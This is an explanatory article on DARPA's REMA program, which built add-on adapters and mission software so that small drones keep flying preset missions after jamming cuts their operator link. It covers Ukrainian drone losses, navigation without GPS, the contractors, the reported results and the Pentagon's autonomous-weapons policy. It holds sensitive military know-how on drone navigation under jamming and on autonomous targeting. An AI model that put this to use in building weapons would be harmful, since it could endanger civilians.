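# DARPA's REMA program: add-on autonomy for commercial and military drones

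## Why jamming stops small drones, and what DARPA wanted to change

Rapid Experimental Missionized Autonomy (REMA) was an 18-month research program run by the Tactical Technology Office of the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). It aimed to build an add-on unit and software that would let many kinds of small drone continue a set mission after jamming cut the radio link to the operator. DARPA now lists REMA as complete but gives no completion date.

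DARPA posted the REMA solicitation, its call for proposals, on 11 September 2023, according to the copy of the notice in HigherGov's *Rapid Experimental Missionized Autonomy (REMA)*, and DARPA (2023) announced the program publicly the next day. On 8 February 2024, DARPA (2024) named the contractors and gave December 2023 as the start of the first development cycle. Press accounts sometimes date the program's start to February 2024, including DefenseMirror's *DARPA's REMA Program to Enable Drones Hit by Electronic Warfare Systems* (2024), which reported on 9 February that DARPA had launched it.

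### What jamming takes away

A remotely piloted drone carries a flight controller, a small computer that reads the aircraft's motion sensors many times a second and adjusts the motors to keep it level. The flight controller works without radio, but almost everything else that makes a cheap drone useful depends on radio signals. A satellite navigation receiver, for GPS or a similar system, supplies the drone's position, which lets it hover in wind, fly between waypoints and return to its take-off point. The operator link, the radio connection between pilot and aircraft, carries commands to the drone and video or data back.

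Jamming means transmitting radio noise or false signals so that the drone loses its operator link, its satellite navigation, or both. A jammer has an advantage when it is closer to the drone than the pilot is, because in open air the power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance from the transmitter. A drone 5 km from its pilot and 1 km from an equally powerful jammer receives 25 times as much power from the jammer as from the pilot, and the ratio grows as the drone flies toward the enemy. Satellite navigation signals are even weaker because the satellites orbit some 20,000 km up, so a modest transmitter on the ground can drown them out or replace them with a stronger counterfeit.

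A stock drone (one flown as the maker sold it) responds to jamming differently depending on which signal it loses. If only the operator link fails, the flight controller runs the maker's programmed fail-safe, usually hovering, landing or flying back to the take-off point. If only satellite navigation fails, the pilot still has live video and can steer by eye, but the drone drifts and the coordinates of whatever it films become unreliable, so a drone that finds targets for artillery loses most of its value. If both fail, the drone can do little more than stay level, and the wind carries it until it lands, hits something or runs out of battery.

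In its 2023 announcement, DARPA summarised the effects of jamming as three outcomes: the drone aborts its mission, returns to its starting point, or crashes. The operator necessarily loses the aircraft only in a crash, but all three outcomes end the mission, which is enough for the side doing the jamming. *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting* (2022), a study by Zabrodskyi and colleagues for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, likewise argues that defenders can defeat a drone by stopping it from doing its job.

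### The evidence from Ukraine

Russian forces had a great deal of jamming equipment in Ukraine. Zabrodskyi and colleagues put the concentration at up to ten electronic warfare complexes per 20 km of front during the fighting for Donbas in 2022. A year later, *Meatgrinder* (Watling and Reynolds, 2023), another RUSI study, found roughly one major system per 10 km, usually about 7 km behind the front line. There were fewer large systems along the front, but smaller ones had spread to lower-level units. Ukrainian forces estimated that each platoon of Russian line infantry now had at least one counter-drone system, usually a directional jammer or equipment for hijacking a drone's controls.

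The number of drones this stopped is less certain than commonly quoted figures suggest. In the earliest good estimate, Zabrodskyi and colleagues reported that the enemy or the conditions destroyed around 90% of the drones Ukrainian forces used between February and July 2022. Quadcopters lasted about three flights on average and fixed-wing drones about six. Only around a third of missions succeeded, so each quadcopter made about one useful flight on average, if quadcopters succeeded about as often as other drones.

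The 90% figure counts drones destroyed by any means, including gunfire and missiles, so it does not measure losses to jamming. The study also gives reasons why missions failed, but no percentages. Some drones reached the chosen spot when no target was there. More often, Russian forces had disrupted the drone electronically while it was under control, dazzled its sensors, or denied it the navigation it needed to determine a target's position.

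In the body of their May 2023 report, Watling and Reynolds write that Russian interference with navigation was "contributing" to losses of about 10,000 drones a month, citing three interviews in a footnote. In the executive summary, they omit the qualifier and place the number directly after two sentences on electronic warfare, so readers can easily mistake a total for all causes for a count of jammed drones. UAS Vision, a drone news site, noted that the three sources were unnamed Ukrainian officers and that the report did not specify which models made up the total.

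Yuri Shchyhol, then head of Ukraine's state special communications service, soon gave a much lower number. He said on television in late August 2023 that Ukraine was losing 40 to 45 reconnaissance drones a day, from small Mavic quadcopters to large professional aircraft. That is about 1,200 to 1,350 a month, or about an eighth of the RUSI figure. Business Insider's *Russia and Ukraine are filling the sky with drones* (2023) left open whether the think tank had overstated the losses or Ukrainian officials were playing them down. Neither may have done so, because Shchyhol counted only reconnaissance drones. A total that included attack drones, many of which are designed to fly one way, would be far larger.

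The last figure, and the one most often linked to REMA, comes from General Sir Patrick Sanders, then head of the British Army. Speaking in Washington on 11 March 2024, Sanders said that "up to 80 percent" of drones were not getting through "during one period, recently", and blamed a heavily contested radio spectrum and effective Russian electronic warfare. The transcript is in CSIS's *A Conversation with the AUKUS Army Chiefs on Land Power's Contribution* (2024). In an article on REMA, the trade publication Army Technology paraphrased the remark as a Russian success rate of around 80%, but Sanders gave an upper bound, for an unnamed period, on the share of drones that failed to arrive. His is the only one of these figures attributed mainly to jamming, but he was speaking six months after DARPA issued its solicitation, so the remark cannot count as evidence for 2022 or 2023.

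Skilled Ukrainian crews could already partly work around jamming. They programmed the flight path in advance, kept the drone behind terrain, and in some cases had it transmit nothing and collected the pictures after it landed. Zabrodskyi and colleagues found that these methods helped drones survive, but the pictures often arrived after the enemy had moved, and somebody had to guess beforehand where to point the camera. The same study found that Russian forces could shut down communications over a small area or for a short time, but not everywhere for long. A pilot could therefore fly a drone by hand until the jamming began, and a drone that could cross the jammed stretch unaided had a fair chance of reconnecting with its operator on the far side. REMA aimed to give drones that ability.

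### DARPA and the drones it had in mind

The US government founded DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The agency has no laboratories of its own, so its program managers pay companies, universities and outside laboratories, which DARPA calls performers, to try to meet a stated goal by a stated date. The Tactical Technology Office does this for aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and other military systems. The result is normally a demonstration. A military service must then decide to pay for the technology and put it into use, a handover known as transition.

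REMA followed this pattern. In DARPA's release naming the performers, program manager Lael Rudd called it "the demonstrator for rapid ideation and tech development". He told Army Technology in spring 2024 that the use of the technology in particular missions was "up to the services". The article's statement that DARPA does not develop weapon systems fairly describes REMA, which included no munition, but the agency has paid for weapons in other programs, including the prototype of the Navy's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile.

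DefenseScoop's *Pentagon soliciting industry for adapter and software to convert remotely piloted drones* (2023) quoted the solicitation as covering "remotely operated group 1-3 stock commercial and military drones". The Pentagon sorts its drones into five groups by maximum take-off weight, normal operating altitude and speed. Group 1 drones weigh up to 20 pounds (9 kg), Group 2 from 21 to 55 pounds (25 kg), and Group 3 from 55 to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kg). Groups 4 and 5 cover heavier drones. FAA's *Section 3. Large UAS (MGOW 55 Pounds or More)* points out that the scheme does not apply to civil aircraft, so for a commercial quadcopter the group is only a guide to size.

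Drones within these limits vary widely in weight. A Mavic weighs about two pounds, while the Army's catapult-launched Shadow, a Group 3 aircraft, weighs more than 400. DARPA was asking for one kind of adapter that could serve both ends of that range and work on drones already in the inventory. Soldiers already had thousands of remotely piloted drones, which would not benefit from autonomy built into future aircraft.

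### Continuing a "predefined mission"

The aim was narrow. In its first announcement, DARPA said a drone with the REMA adapter was to "autonomously continue its predefined mission when connection to the operator is lost". A person would set the mission before take-off, and the software would complete it if the drone lost contact with the pilot.

REMA assumed that jamming would cut the operator link and dealt with what the drone did next. Radios that hop between frequencies and antennas that listen in only one direction, by contrast, are meant to keep the link alive. DARPA blurs this distinction in its publicity by promising to "render ineffective" the enemy's countermeasures. Jamming would still cut off the pilot, along with any live video and any chance to change the plan, but the drone would keep working. The program also planned for the pilot to regain control. In one planned test described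 by DefenseScoop, a drone would continue along a preset reconnaissance route after jamming and then return to remote control.

Many stock drones could already fly back to their starting point when the link failed, and DARPA counted this among the failures it wanted to end. DefenseMirror mistakenly described REMA as a system for bringing drones home. The mistake is understandable, because one mission suggested in the solicitation was to scout an area and return with stored pictures, but in that mission the drone returns after finishing its work.

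A drone that loses contact with its operator can continue a preset route fairly easily if it still has GPS, since many ordinary autopilots could already fly a list of waypoints without a pilot. Without GPS, it must work out its position by other means, and its motion sensors alone are accurate enough only for a short time. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration, small for a cheap sensor, grows into a position error of ½ × 0.01 × t² metres after t seconds, or 18 metres after one minute and 450 after five. Even the Russian Orlan-10, a reconnaissance drone that Zabrodskyi and colleagues singled out as difficult to counter, had inertial navigation that allowed too little for the wind. In its 2023 and 2024 announcements, DARPA mentioned only the link between operator and drone. Rudd went further in the interview with Army Technology, saying that a drone with neither communications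 nor GPS would "still go around and find targets of interest" and could then fly back to its operator.

That example also stretches the word "predefined", because a search leaves the software something to choose, unlike a fixed route. A person picks the task, and target recognition software then picks out which objects on the ground fit it. This is still far from a drone that sets its own mission, and further from the claim in the title of The Debrief's *DARPA's New REMA Program is Turning Ordinary Drones into Autonomous Killing Machines*, which the article immediately qualifies with "Kind of." But Rudd did not rule out that the autonomy could become part of the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, if a military service chose to use it that way.

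## September 2023: the design DARPA asked for

In solicitation DARPA-PS-23-12, DARPA asked companies for an adapter that connects to a drone and mission software that runs on the adapter and flies the drone when the operator cannot. The companies were to deliver new versions every three months at first and eventually every month. The government would run an online store to test and distribute the software.

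In REMA, "missionized", which is not a standard engineering term, refers to software written for one kind of mission, such as scouting a route, rather than for flying in general. The Tactical Technology Office later made "Missionized Autonomy" one of its standing research interests. DARPA's *TTO Office Wide (OW) BAA* (2024), a general call for proposals, defines it more broadly, covering cooperation between different kinds of vehicle and control of many machines by one person. None of REMA's reported challenges calls for more than one drone.

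### The adapter, the mission software and the cloud store

DARPA wanted the adapter to detect the type of drone it was on and then "adjust operational parameters" so that the drone could accept the mission software. DARPA did not specify the parameters, but the software has to account for differences between drones. For example, a quadcopter can stop in mid-air, unlike a fixed-wing aircraft, and even two quadcopters may differ in top speed, battery life and command format.

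The adapter was to detect the drone "agnostically". Rudd later told Army Technology that the developers tried new drone models in each cycle, and that the adapter gained those models while still working with all the earlier ones. This is less ambitious than an adapter that works on models its developers have never seen. DARPA's 2023 announcement describes the contractors' task as a subsystem for "a variety of" commercial small drones, but it also quotes Rudd promising an adapter that "works with all commercial drones, regardless of manufacturer". The solicitation, as DefenseScoop reported it, supports the narrower goal of working with a wide variety of stock drones from multiple countries.

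Edwards (2024), in *DARPA Collecting Abstracts for Rapid Experimental Missionized Autonomy Program*, explained how the two parts fit together. (The article is dated June 2024, but its deadlines show that it comes from September 2023.) The adapter, which DARPA calls DA2, is the interface to the physical drone. The mission software, or MAS, works through the adapter to let a remotely piloted drone carry out a mission itself. The software works out where the drone should go next, and the adapter translates this into commands that the particular drone accepts. Because the crew would load the software before each flight, the same drone could map a village one day and scout a road the next with no change of hardware.

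Frequent updates would have been of little use without the cloud store. Developers would upload their software to this government-maintained environment, where it could be tested and evaluated before going out to users. The government, rather than each contractor, would also control which version a unit received. A crew would need a network connection to download a new version but not to fly with it.

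DARPA made much less public about the hardware. Neither the notice that HigherGov copied nor the press coverage of the solicitation gives a maximum weight, a power limit, a unit price or a technical standard for the interface. Weight matters because the same kind of adapter has to suit very different aircraft. A 100-gram adapter (an assumed figure) would add about 11% to the weight of a two-pound Mavic but less than 0.1% to that of a 400-pound Shadow. The extra weight would shorten the Mavic's flights, as would any power the adapter drew from the drone's battery. Rudd told Army Technology that the battery was the only limit he saw on how long a drone could operate autonomously, which makes the missing weight and power limits more important.

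### Why separate the adapter from the software

Keeping the two parts separate can reduce the amount of development work. Suppose a military has 20 types of drone and wants them to fly 10 kinds of mission. If developers write each mission program separately for each type of drone, they have up to 200 pieces of work (20 × 10). With a common interface, they connect each type of drone to the interface once and write each mission program once, which makes about 30 pieces (20 + 10).

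The difference is largest when something new is added. An eleventh mission would take 20 pieces of work without the common interface and one with it. This was probably the main attraction for a program that meant to deliver new mission functions every month. However, the interface is of little use to anyone who wants a single function. Fitting one mission to 20 drones would take 21 pieces of work with the interface and 20 without it, so a company that wants to add one feature to its own drone has no reason to build a general adapter.

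The calculation also counts every piece of work equally, though some pieces are far harder than others. DARPA wanted to use drones as sold, and some makers do not publish the commands their flight controllers accept or do not let outside equipment send those commands. Connecting one such drone could take longer than writing several mission programs, and the maker's next software update might break the connection.

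Sensors are another difficulty, because an interface can pass on only the data a drone collects. A mapping program that needs a downward-facing camera will not work on a drone whose only camera is fixed forward. The developers could put sensors in the adapter, which would add weight and expense, or write the software for the least capable drone on the list. They could also accept that some drones will never fly some missions. DARPA leaves the choice open in its public descriptions.

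The interface also doesn't cut testing as much as it cuts programming. Thirty pieces of work still produce 200 combinations of drone and mission, and a fault may appear in only one of them. To fly every combination once before a monthly release, a team would need about nine test flights each working day. In practice it would test a sample, and users would find some of the faults it missed.

### One jammed flight, with and without the adapter

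In this example, which uses invented numbers, a crew sends a quadcopter flying at 10 metres per second to photograph a road junction 5 km away. Russian jamming blocks both the operator link and satellite navigation over the last 3 km of the route.

Without the adapter, the pilot flies the first 2 km by watching the video. At the edge of the jammed area, the picture breaks up and the pilot's commands stop arriving. The drone then cannot fly home and drifts with the wind. The crew gets no picture of the junction and may lose the drone.

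With the adapter, the crew loads the reconnaissance software and enters the route on the ground, and the adapter identifies the drone and applies the right settings. The pilot flies the first 2 km as before. When the commands stop, the mission software takes over and steers for the junction, starting from the last reliable position. It records images there and turns back. Five minutes later the drone leaves the jammed area, the operator link returns, and the pilot can take control again. The drone has been out of contact for at least ten minutes, and the images are at least five minutes old when the crew receives them. Images that old are still useful for a bridge or a trench, but less so for a moving vehicle.

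Finding the junction is the hard part. Without satellite navigation, the software can estimate the drone's position by dead reckoning, using its heading, its speed and the time elapsed. If the heading is wrong by 2 degrees, after 3 km the drone is 3,000 × sin 2°, or about 105 metres, to one side of its intended position. From a height of 100 metres, a camera pointing straight down with an 80-degree field of view covers only about 84 metres to each side, so the junction would be outside the picture. Wind can cause a larger error. If the software does not allow for a crosswind of 1 metre per second, the drone drifts 300 metres in the five minutes it takes to fly those 3 km.

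Camera images can reduce these errors. Software can measure how far features on the ground move between one image and the next and, if it has the drone's height, convert that movement into speed over the ground. This detects sideways drift caused by wind, which a compass cannot. But the error still grows with distance. If the height is 5% too large, every distance calculated from it is also 5% too large, which is 150 metres over 3 km.

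Software can also compare the camera's view with a stored map or satellite photograph. A good match gives the drone's position directly and removes the error that has built up since the last match. The method works poorly over water, snow or uniform fields, which offer few features to match. An ordinary camera is of little use at night, and shelling can change the ground until it no longer resembles the stored picture. The drone can use dead reckoning between matches, but it needs a new match before the error grows too large. DARPA did not publicly prescribe any of these methods.

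### The planned challenges

DARPA organised the work around "spiral challenges", problems the contractors would solve in successive development cycles using drones supplied by the Pentagon. According to DefenseScoop, the planned challenges concentrated on electronic warfare. Besides flying the preset reconnaissance route and returning to remote control, the drone would have to respond to jamming by flying to a waypoint or to a location the operator had selected with a cursor in the video.

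Flying to a location selected in the video is harder than flying to a waypoint. A waypoint is a set of coordinates, so the software only needs to work out where the drone is in relation to it. A location selected in the video starts as a spot in an image. The software has to either convert that spot into a place on the ground, which requires the drone's position and the camera's angle, or keep finding the same feature in later images as the view changes. Selecting locations this way gives the operator more freedom, because a pilot who notices something interesting just before the link fails can still send the drone to look at it.

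DefenseScoop also listed five challenges that DARPA might add:

- mapping features on the ground automatically
- flying from point to point through urban terrain
- scouting an area and broadcasting any objects of interest
- scouting an area and returning with stored images and video
- scouting an area and distracting an adversary "through repeated close approaches"

These tasks would make very different demands on the drone. A mapping flight can follow a regular pattern high above any obstacle, although errors in the drone's position become errors in the map. A drone flying below the rooftops in a city has to detect and avoid walls and wires, and many stock drones lack the sensors to do this in every direction. Jamming that blocks the operator link may also block a broadcast of an object's location, but a short message has a better chance of getting through than live video because the drone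 can repeat it many times. Storing the images avoids using the radio, but the operator has to wait for them until the drone returns. Distraction is the only task meant to affect the enemy's behaviour directly instead of collecting information.

The reported descriptions do not include distances, jamming strengths or success rates. They refer only to a drone "being jammed", not to whether it would lose satellite navigation as well as the operator link. A short flight on working GPS and a long flight on camera images alone would therefore both fit the descriptions.

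### Ten thousand drones a month

DARPA required companies to propose a way to install the adapter and software on up to 10,000 drones a month "without excessive effort", DefenseScoop reported. The number matches the monthly Ukrainian drone losses that Watling and Reynolds had reported that May, though this may be a coincidence.

In a month with 22 working days, 10,000 drones comes to about 455 a day. If each installation took ten minutes (again an assumption), the work would take about 76 person-hours a day, or about ten people working full shifts, which a single workshop could manage. At an hour per drone, it would take 57 people, and a 15-minute check flight for every drone would require another 14.

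The phrase "without excessive effort" therefore limits the design fairly tightly, although DARPA attached no number to it. Ten minutes might be enough to mount a unit, plug it in, load the software and run an automatic check, but not to open the drone, solder wires to its circuit board and calibrate each aircraft by hand. It also helps if the adapter can identify the drone automatically, because an installer who faces 20 models in one day has little time to look up the settings for each. Drones with an accessible data port are the easiest to equip quickly, but a stock drone with a closed flight controller may not have one.

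DARPA required a method of installing adapters but did not order 10,000 of them. Aviation Week's *DARPA Seeks To Adapt Thousands Of Drones With Military Autonomy* opened with the prospect of the military acquiring and adapting tens of thousands of small commercial drones. Adapting that many would take a few months at the rate DARPA specified, but a military service would first have to buy the drones and the adapters.

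### Schedule and contract terms

The 18-month program was to include up to 15 development cycles, which DARPA called spirals. Each would start with a meeting of the contractors, at a different location chosen by the government each time, and at the end the contractors had to demonstrate that spiral's product. Rudd contrasted this with the "sprints" common in commercial software development, which he associated with adding capabilities piece by piece. Each spiral was supposed to end with a complete product that a military service could take over. A government team would then advise the contractors on what to build next.

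Fifteen spirals would fit into 18 months only if they became shorter almost at once. If the first spiral takes three months and each spiral lasts a whole number of months, the other 14 must be one spiral of two months and 13 of one month. A second three-month spiral would reduce the maximum to 14. A more gradual schedule, with two spirals of three months, three of two months and six of one month, would give 11. "Up to 15" was therefore the most that would fit, and DARPA could have kept to its plan with noticeably fewer.

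A one-month spiral has about 22 working days. If the opening meeting and the final demonstration take two days each, that leaves 18 days to write the software, install it on the drones, fly them and fix what goes wrong. That is plausible for a new mission program that uses an existing interface, but very short for new hardware. The monthly pace therefore made sense only if the adapter changed little after the early spirals. DARPA justified the pace by the need to "outpace adversarial countermeasures". Software updates can help with that if the drone already has the sensors the new software needs.

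Defense Daily, a trade publication, reported that the program would end with a final test and delivery in late February 2024. That date fits the end of the first spiral but not of the whole 18-month program, because DARPA expected to make its awards in November 2023 and the first spiral would last three months.

DARPA chose to make the awards through other transaction agreements, which are contracts for research and prototypes that are exempt from most standard procurement rules. It said in the solicitation that it wanted to "minimize the administrative burden of entry" and get teams working sooner. Companies could ask questions until 19 September and had to submit a short abstract by 3 October, 22 days after the notice appeared. DARPA would tell the selected companies by 10 October and hear their oral presentations by the end of the month. DefenseScoop described the process as a "30-days-to-award"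 model. The timetable probably favoured companies that already had drone autonomy software they could adapt, since three weeks is little time to design a new system. DARPA later said it took 70 business days to get from the announcement to contract awards, which would put the awards in the second half of December.

The agreements were to be worth up to $25 million in total, which Aviation Week described as spread across multiple awards. That works out at about $1.4 million a month for all the contractors together. If DARPA had spent the entire sum on equipping a single month's 10,000 drones, it would have had $2,500 for each and nothing left for development. REMA had only one phase, so there was no formal point at which DARPA would decide whether to keep funding it, but Rudd told Army Technology that the program could lose its support at any time if it did not deliver.

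## December 2023 to completion: the contractors, the work and the reported results

DARPA hired five companies for REMA. Anduril and RTX were to build the adapter, and Leidos, Northrop Grumman and SoarTech were to write the mission software. RTX, formerly Raytheon Technologies, and Northrop Grumman are among the largest American weapons makers. Leidos sells mainly engineering and computing services to the government. Anduril, a much younger company, makes drones and the software that controls them. SoarTech, a small Michigan company, specialises in military artificial intelligence.

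### Rivals working on one product

Cooper reported in *DARPA Selects 5 Companies to Develop Autonomous Capability for Commercial, Military Drones* that the companies' roles followed the two-part design, so neither group could deliver a working system alone. In DARPA's release, program manager Lael Rudd said the five were "working as a conglomerate without firewalls". A firewall here is a rule that keeps one company's technical information from another. Defence companies often want such rules even when they work for the same customer, because they expect to compete for the next contract.

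The short development cycles gave DARPA a practical reason to do without them. If a drone ignores a command in a test flight, the fault may be in the mission software, the adapter or the drone. Engineers who can read each other's code may find it in a day, but sending every question through a formal exchange between companies could use up much of a one-month spiral.

The arrangement also had drawbacks. Anduril and Northrop Grumman both make drones, so they had a commercial reason not to put their best software into a product that would improve other makers' aircraft. Ownership is another difficulty, because other transaction agreements let the government and a company negotiate who may use and sell the resulting code, and DARPA has not published the terms for REMA. A military service that wanted the finished product would need to know which of the five companies could supply, repair and update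 it.

It is also unclear whether Anduril and RTX built one adapter or two. Rudd spoke of "a single product", but Aviation Week's *DARPA Selects Five Companies For Drone Autonomy Program* had reported that the five companies would demonstrate separate platforms with interchangeable autonomy features. Both descriptions could be right if the platforms were different drones running the same software. Two adapters would have given DARPA a fallback, but the software companies would have had to test every mission program on both.

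Neither DARPA nor the trade press gave the value of any company's award. An even split of the $25 million ceiling would have given each of the five companies $5 million, or about $280,000 a month over 18 months, though the actual shares may have been quite different. That monthly sum would pay for about 11 engineers at an assumed $25,000 each, including overheads, with nothing left for hardware or test flights. None of the companies appears to have published an account of its work, so almost everything known about it comes from DARPA, and most of that from Rudd.

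### Seventy business days

DARPA's best-documented achievement in REMA is how quickly it awarded the contracts. It counted 70 business days from announcing the program to making the awards. Counted from 12 September 2023, that period ends on 19 December if only weekends are excluded, or 22 December if the three federal holidays are excluded too, so the process took 98 to 101 calendar days. Army Technology shortened the figure to "70 days", which would put the awards on 21 November, a month too early.

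Defense Daily's *New DARPA Program Looks To Enable Drones To Complete Missions* reported a November target, which DARPA missed by about three weeks. A little over three months is still quick for a competition that ended in five separate agreements, though that excludes the time DARPA spent designing the program before announcing it.

"One of the experiments is actually moving at this pace," Rudd told Army Technology, adding that the government had no technical reason to move more slowly than SpaceX. The contracting shows that DARPA could choose and sign up companies quickly, but there is far less evidence on whether those companies could then build, test and release working drone software every month.

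### The first spiral and Rudd's account of it

The first spiral started in December 2023, with a demonstration due in March 2024. If DARPA signed the agreements between 19 and 22 December, the companies had roughly 10 to 14 weeks to prepare. DARPA said the first challenge concentrated on "developing platforms with agnostic autonomy features", meaning autonomy that does not depend on one model of drone. This was a sensible start because every later mission program would need an adapter that worked on several drones.

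DARPA expected "a full working solution" to that challenge in March. The only public account of what happened is the interview Rudd gave as the spiral ended. It appeared on Army Technology's website and in the April 2024 issue of *Global Defence Technology*. The magazine version, Salerno-Garthwaite's *DARPA delivers on drone autonomy*, states that the agency had delivered on its promise. The two versions have almost the same text and rest on the same conversation, so neither independently confirms the other.

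Rudd said the first spiral had succeeded. When the program ran into problems, he said, it had "failed quickly, and shown that it can fail often" before finding solutions. He also said the five companies were working as a unified team, and presented this as evidence for the Pentagon that competitors could quickly build one product together.

This assessment comes from Rudd, the program manager, who knew the work better than any outsider but was also responsible for it and was speaking while REMA still depended on continued support. His claim is plausible, since ordinary autopilots could already fly a preset route, but he did not say what counted as success. Success could mean anything from one adapter flying two similar quadcopters over an open field with working GPS to ten very different aircraft navigating through heavy jamming.

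The interview contains no test figures. Rudd did not give a completion rate under jamming or say how many flights the teams made, how many types of drone they used, how far the drones flew without contact, or whether the jamming blocked satellite navigation as well as the operator link. Even a good completion rate would not show that the adapter helped without a large enough sample and a comparison with the same drones flying without the adapter. If drones with the adapter completed 18 of 20 jammed flights, the rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. If the jammer blocked only the operator link, and the drones' factory waypoint mode would have completed 17 of the same 20 flights, the adapter would have added very little.

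Several of the qualities Rudd described were still plans at that point. He said the adapter "is going to be backwards compatible" with all previous spirals, but the companies had finished only one spiral, so there was no earlier version to be compatible with. They had also had only one chance to deliver the complete product promised at the end of every spiral, and they had not yet tried a one-month spiral.

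Backward compatibility also becomes harder to maintain as a program goes on. If each spiral adds three drone models, the teams have three to check after the first spiral and 30 after the tenth, when they may have only a month for the whole cycle. If an old model failed its check, they would have to restore compatibility, drop the model or delay the release. Results from a late spiral would therefore be a much better test of REMA's central idea than results from the first.

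### What is known after spring 2024

DARPA appears to have published nothing about any later spiral. The planned 18 months from December 2023 would have ended around June 2025. On its program page, DARPA says REMA "is now complete" but not when it finished, how many of the 15 possible spirals took place or what the companies delivered. DARPA still describes the program's purpose there in the present tense, as "repeatedly providing new and improved autonomy for direct transition", but does not name any military service that received anything.

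DARPA's yearly budget justification books, which it sends to Congress with its funding request, normally describe what a program accomplished, what it will do next and who is expected to take it over. REMA's money probably came from Advanced Aerospace Systems (0603286E), DARPA's budget line for aircraft and missile technology. According to HigherGov's *Advanced Aerospace Systems*, DARPA spent about $239 million under that line in fiscal 2024, and Congress provided $252 million for fiscal 2025. Spread evenly, REMA's $25 million ceiling would come to about $16.7 million a year, or roughly 7% of either total.

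HigherGov's summary of the budget line describes five larger programs by name and identifies the services due to receive the results of two of them: the Navy and Air Force for LongShot, an air-launched drone that carries missiles, and the Air Force for a project on AI in air combat. Among the remaining efforts, it lists "rapidly enhancing drone autonomy", which fits REMA, but it gives no program name, amount or recipient. The fiscal 2026 request is zero because DARPA moved all the line's work to another line, Advanced Complex Systems (0603468E), starting that year.

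DARPA has named no recipient for REMA's technology, and no military unit has publicly reported using the adapter. DARPA has disclosed more about the transition of ALIAS, another of its autonomy programs, which funded an automation system that can fly existing aircraft, including helicopters. The agency has announced that the Army received an experimental Black Hawk with that system for operational testing, under an agreement with the Army office that manages utility helicopters.

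This silence is consistent with several outcomes. A military service may have taken over the technology without announcing it, since details of how a drone navigates under jamming would help an enemy stop it. The companies may have reused parts of the code in their own products. The adapter may have worked but no service wanted to pay for it, or it may never have worked well enough on a wide range of drones. The available evidence does not favour any of these outcomes. A final test report, a count of the drones the adapter could control, or a purchase contract would help settle the matter.

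### Could the adapter become part of a weapon?

Rudd told Army Technology that DARPA would not make a system that carried a munition. That restriction kept REMA unarmed but did not stop the military services from using its autonomy in the kill chain.

One possible REMA mission was to search an area and broadcast any objects of interest. An unarmed drone on such a mission could still be part of the kill chain if an artillery crew fired at the coordinates it broadcast, but people would have made the decision to strike. Attaching an explosive to the drone raises a different problem, because the software would then control the weapon as well as the search.

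The main objection to an armed version is that nobody can call it off after the operator link fails. If the drone loses contact with five minutes left to fly, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second can cover 420 metres in that time, and a vehicle at 40 km/h can cover more than 3 km. Civilians may arrive at the target, enemy soldiers may surrender, or friendly troops may move into the area. An armed drone may then kill the wrong people, whereas a scouting drone would give its operator an outdated picture.

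An armed drone that searches for its own target could attack long after launch, at a place nobody had specifically chosen. Supporters of the technology can compare it to an artillery shell, which a gunner cannot recall, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two and is aimed at a place a person has chosen.

DARPA's answer, as far as it gave one, was that the mission is "predefined". The Debrief found this somewhat reassuring, writing that the drones would not be able to start wars on their own, "at least for now". The protection this offers depends on what the operator defines. An operator who orders a strike on a particular bridge has chosen the target before take-off, but if the order is to find and strike armoured vehicles in a given area, the software has to determine whether the object in front of the camera is a tank or a tractor.

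The Pentagon's safeguard is a policy that Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued in November 2012. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the original text on 25 January 2023 and applies to the military services and to defence agencies such as DARPA. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), countries have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. For American use, the directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

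A drone does not change category just because it loses its link to the operator. The table applies the directive's definitions to four possible uses of a REMA drone.

| What the drone does after losing contact | Who selects the target | Likely position under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs a road junction and returns | No target | Outside it, because the drone is unarmed |
| Searches for vehicles and broadcasts their location | People who receive the broadcast | Outside it, although the weapon they fire may be covered |
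| Carries an explosive to a vehicle the pilot marked in the video | The pilot | Semi-autonomous weapon |
| Carries an explosive and searches for a vehicle to attack | The software | Autonomous weapon |

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating a whole kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Under that approach, the unarmed drone in the second row would face closer scrutiny rather than fall outside the rules, because it finds targets for other weapons. If the vehicle in the third row drives behind a building and the software then follows a similar vehicle, the drone will attack something the pilot never selected.

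The directive permits autonomous weapons but requires designs that allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive that review in cases of urgent military need. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or obtain new instructions, and a jammed drone could only break off.

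This partly answers the objection about recall. A time limit set before take-off can stop an attack without any radio signal, and a boundary can keep the drone away from a town. Neither would help if a group of civilians reached the target inside the permitted area two minutes before the limit expired. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) noted that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, so outsiders would also find it hard to check whether a drone derived from REMA had passed the required review.

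On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the secretary how the Pentagon would control the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force. He told NOTUS that taking people out of kill chain decisions would make it easier to kill and therefore easier to go to war (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) described continuing confusion over what counts as an autonomous weapon. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. REMA's planned 18 months fell entirely under the 2023 version, but a military service that armed a REMA drone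 in future would have to follow the version in force at the time.

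## 2024 to 2026: add-on autonomy in Ukraine and in US purchasing

DARPA based REMA on the premises that onboard autonomy is the answer to jamming, that one add-on can serve many kinds of drone, and that the software needs updating about once a month. The best evidence on all three comes from Ukraine, where companies now sell add-on autonomy modules in large numbers. No public evidence shows that any of these modules derives from REMA.

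### Modules for the last few hundred metres

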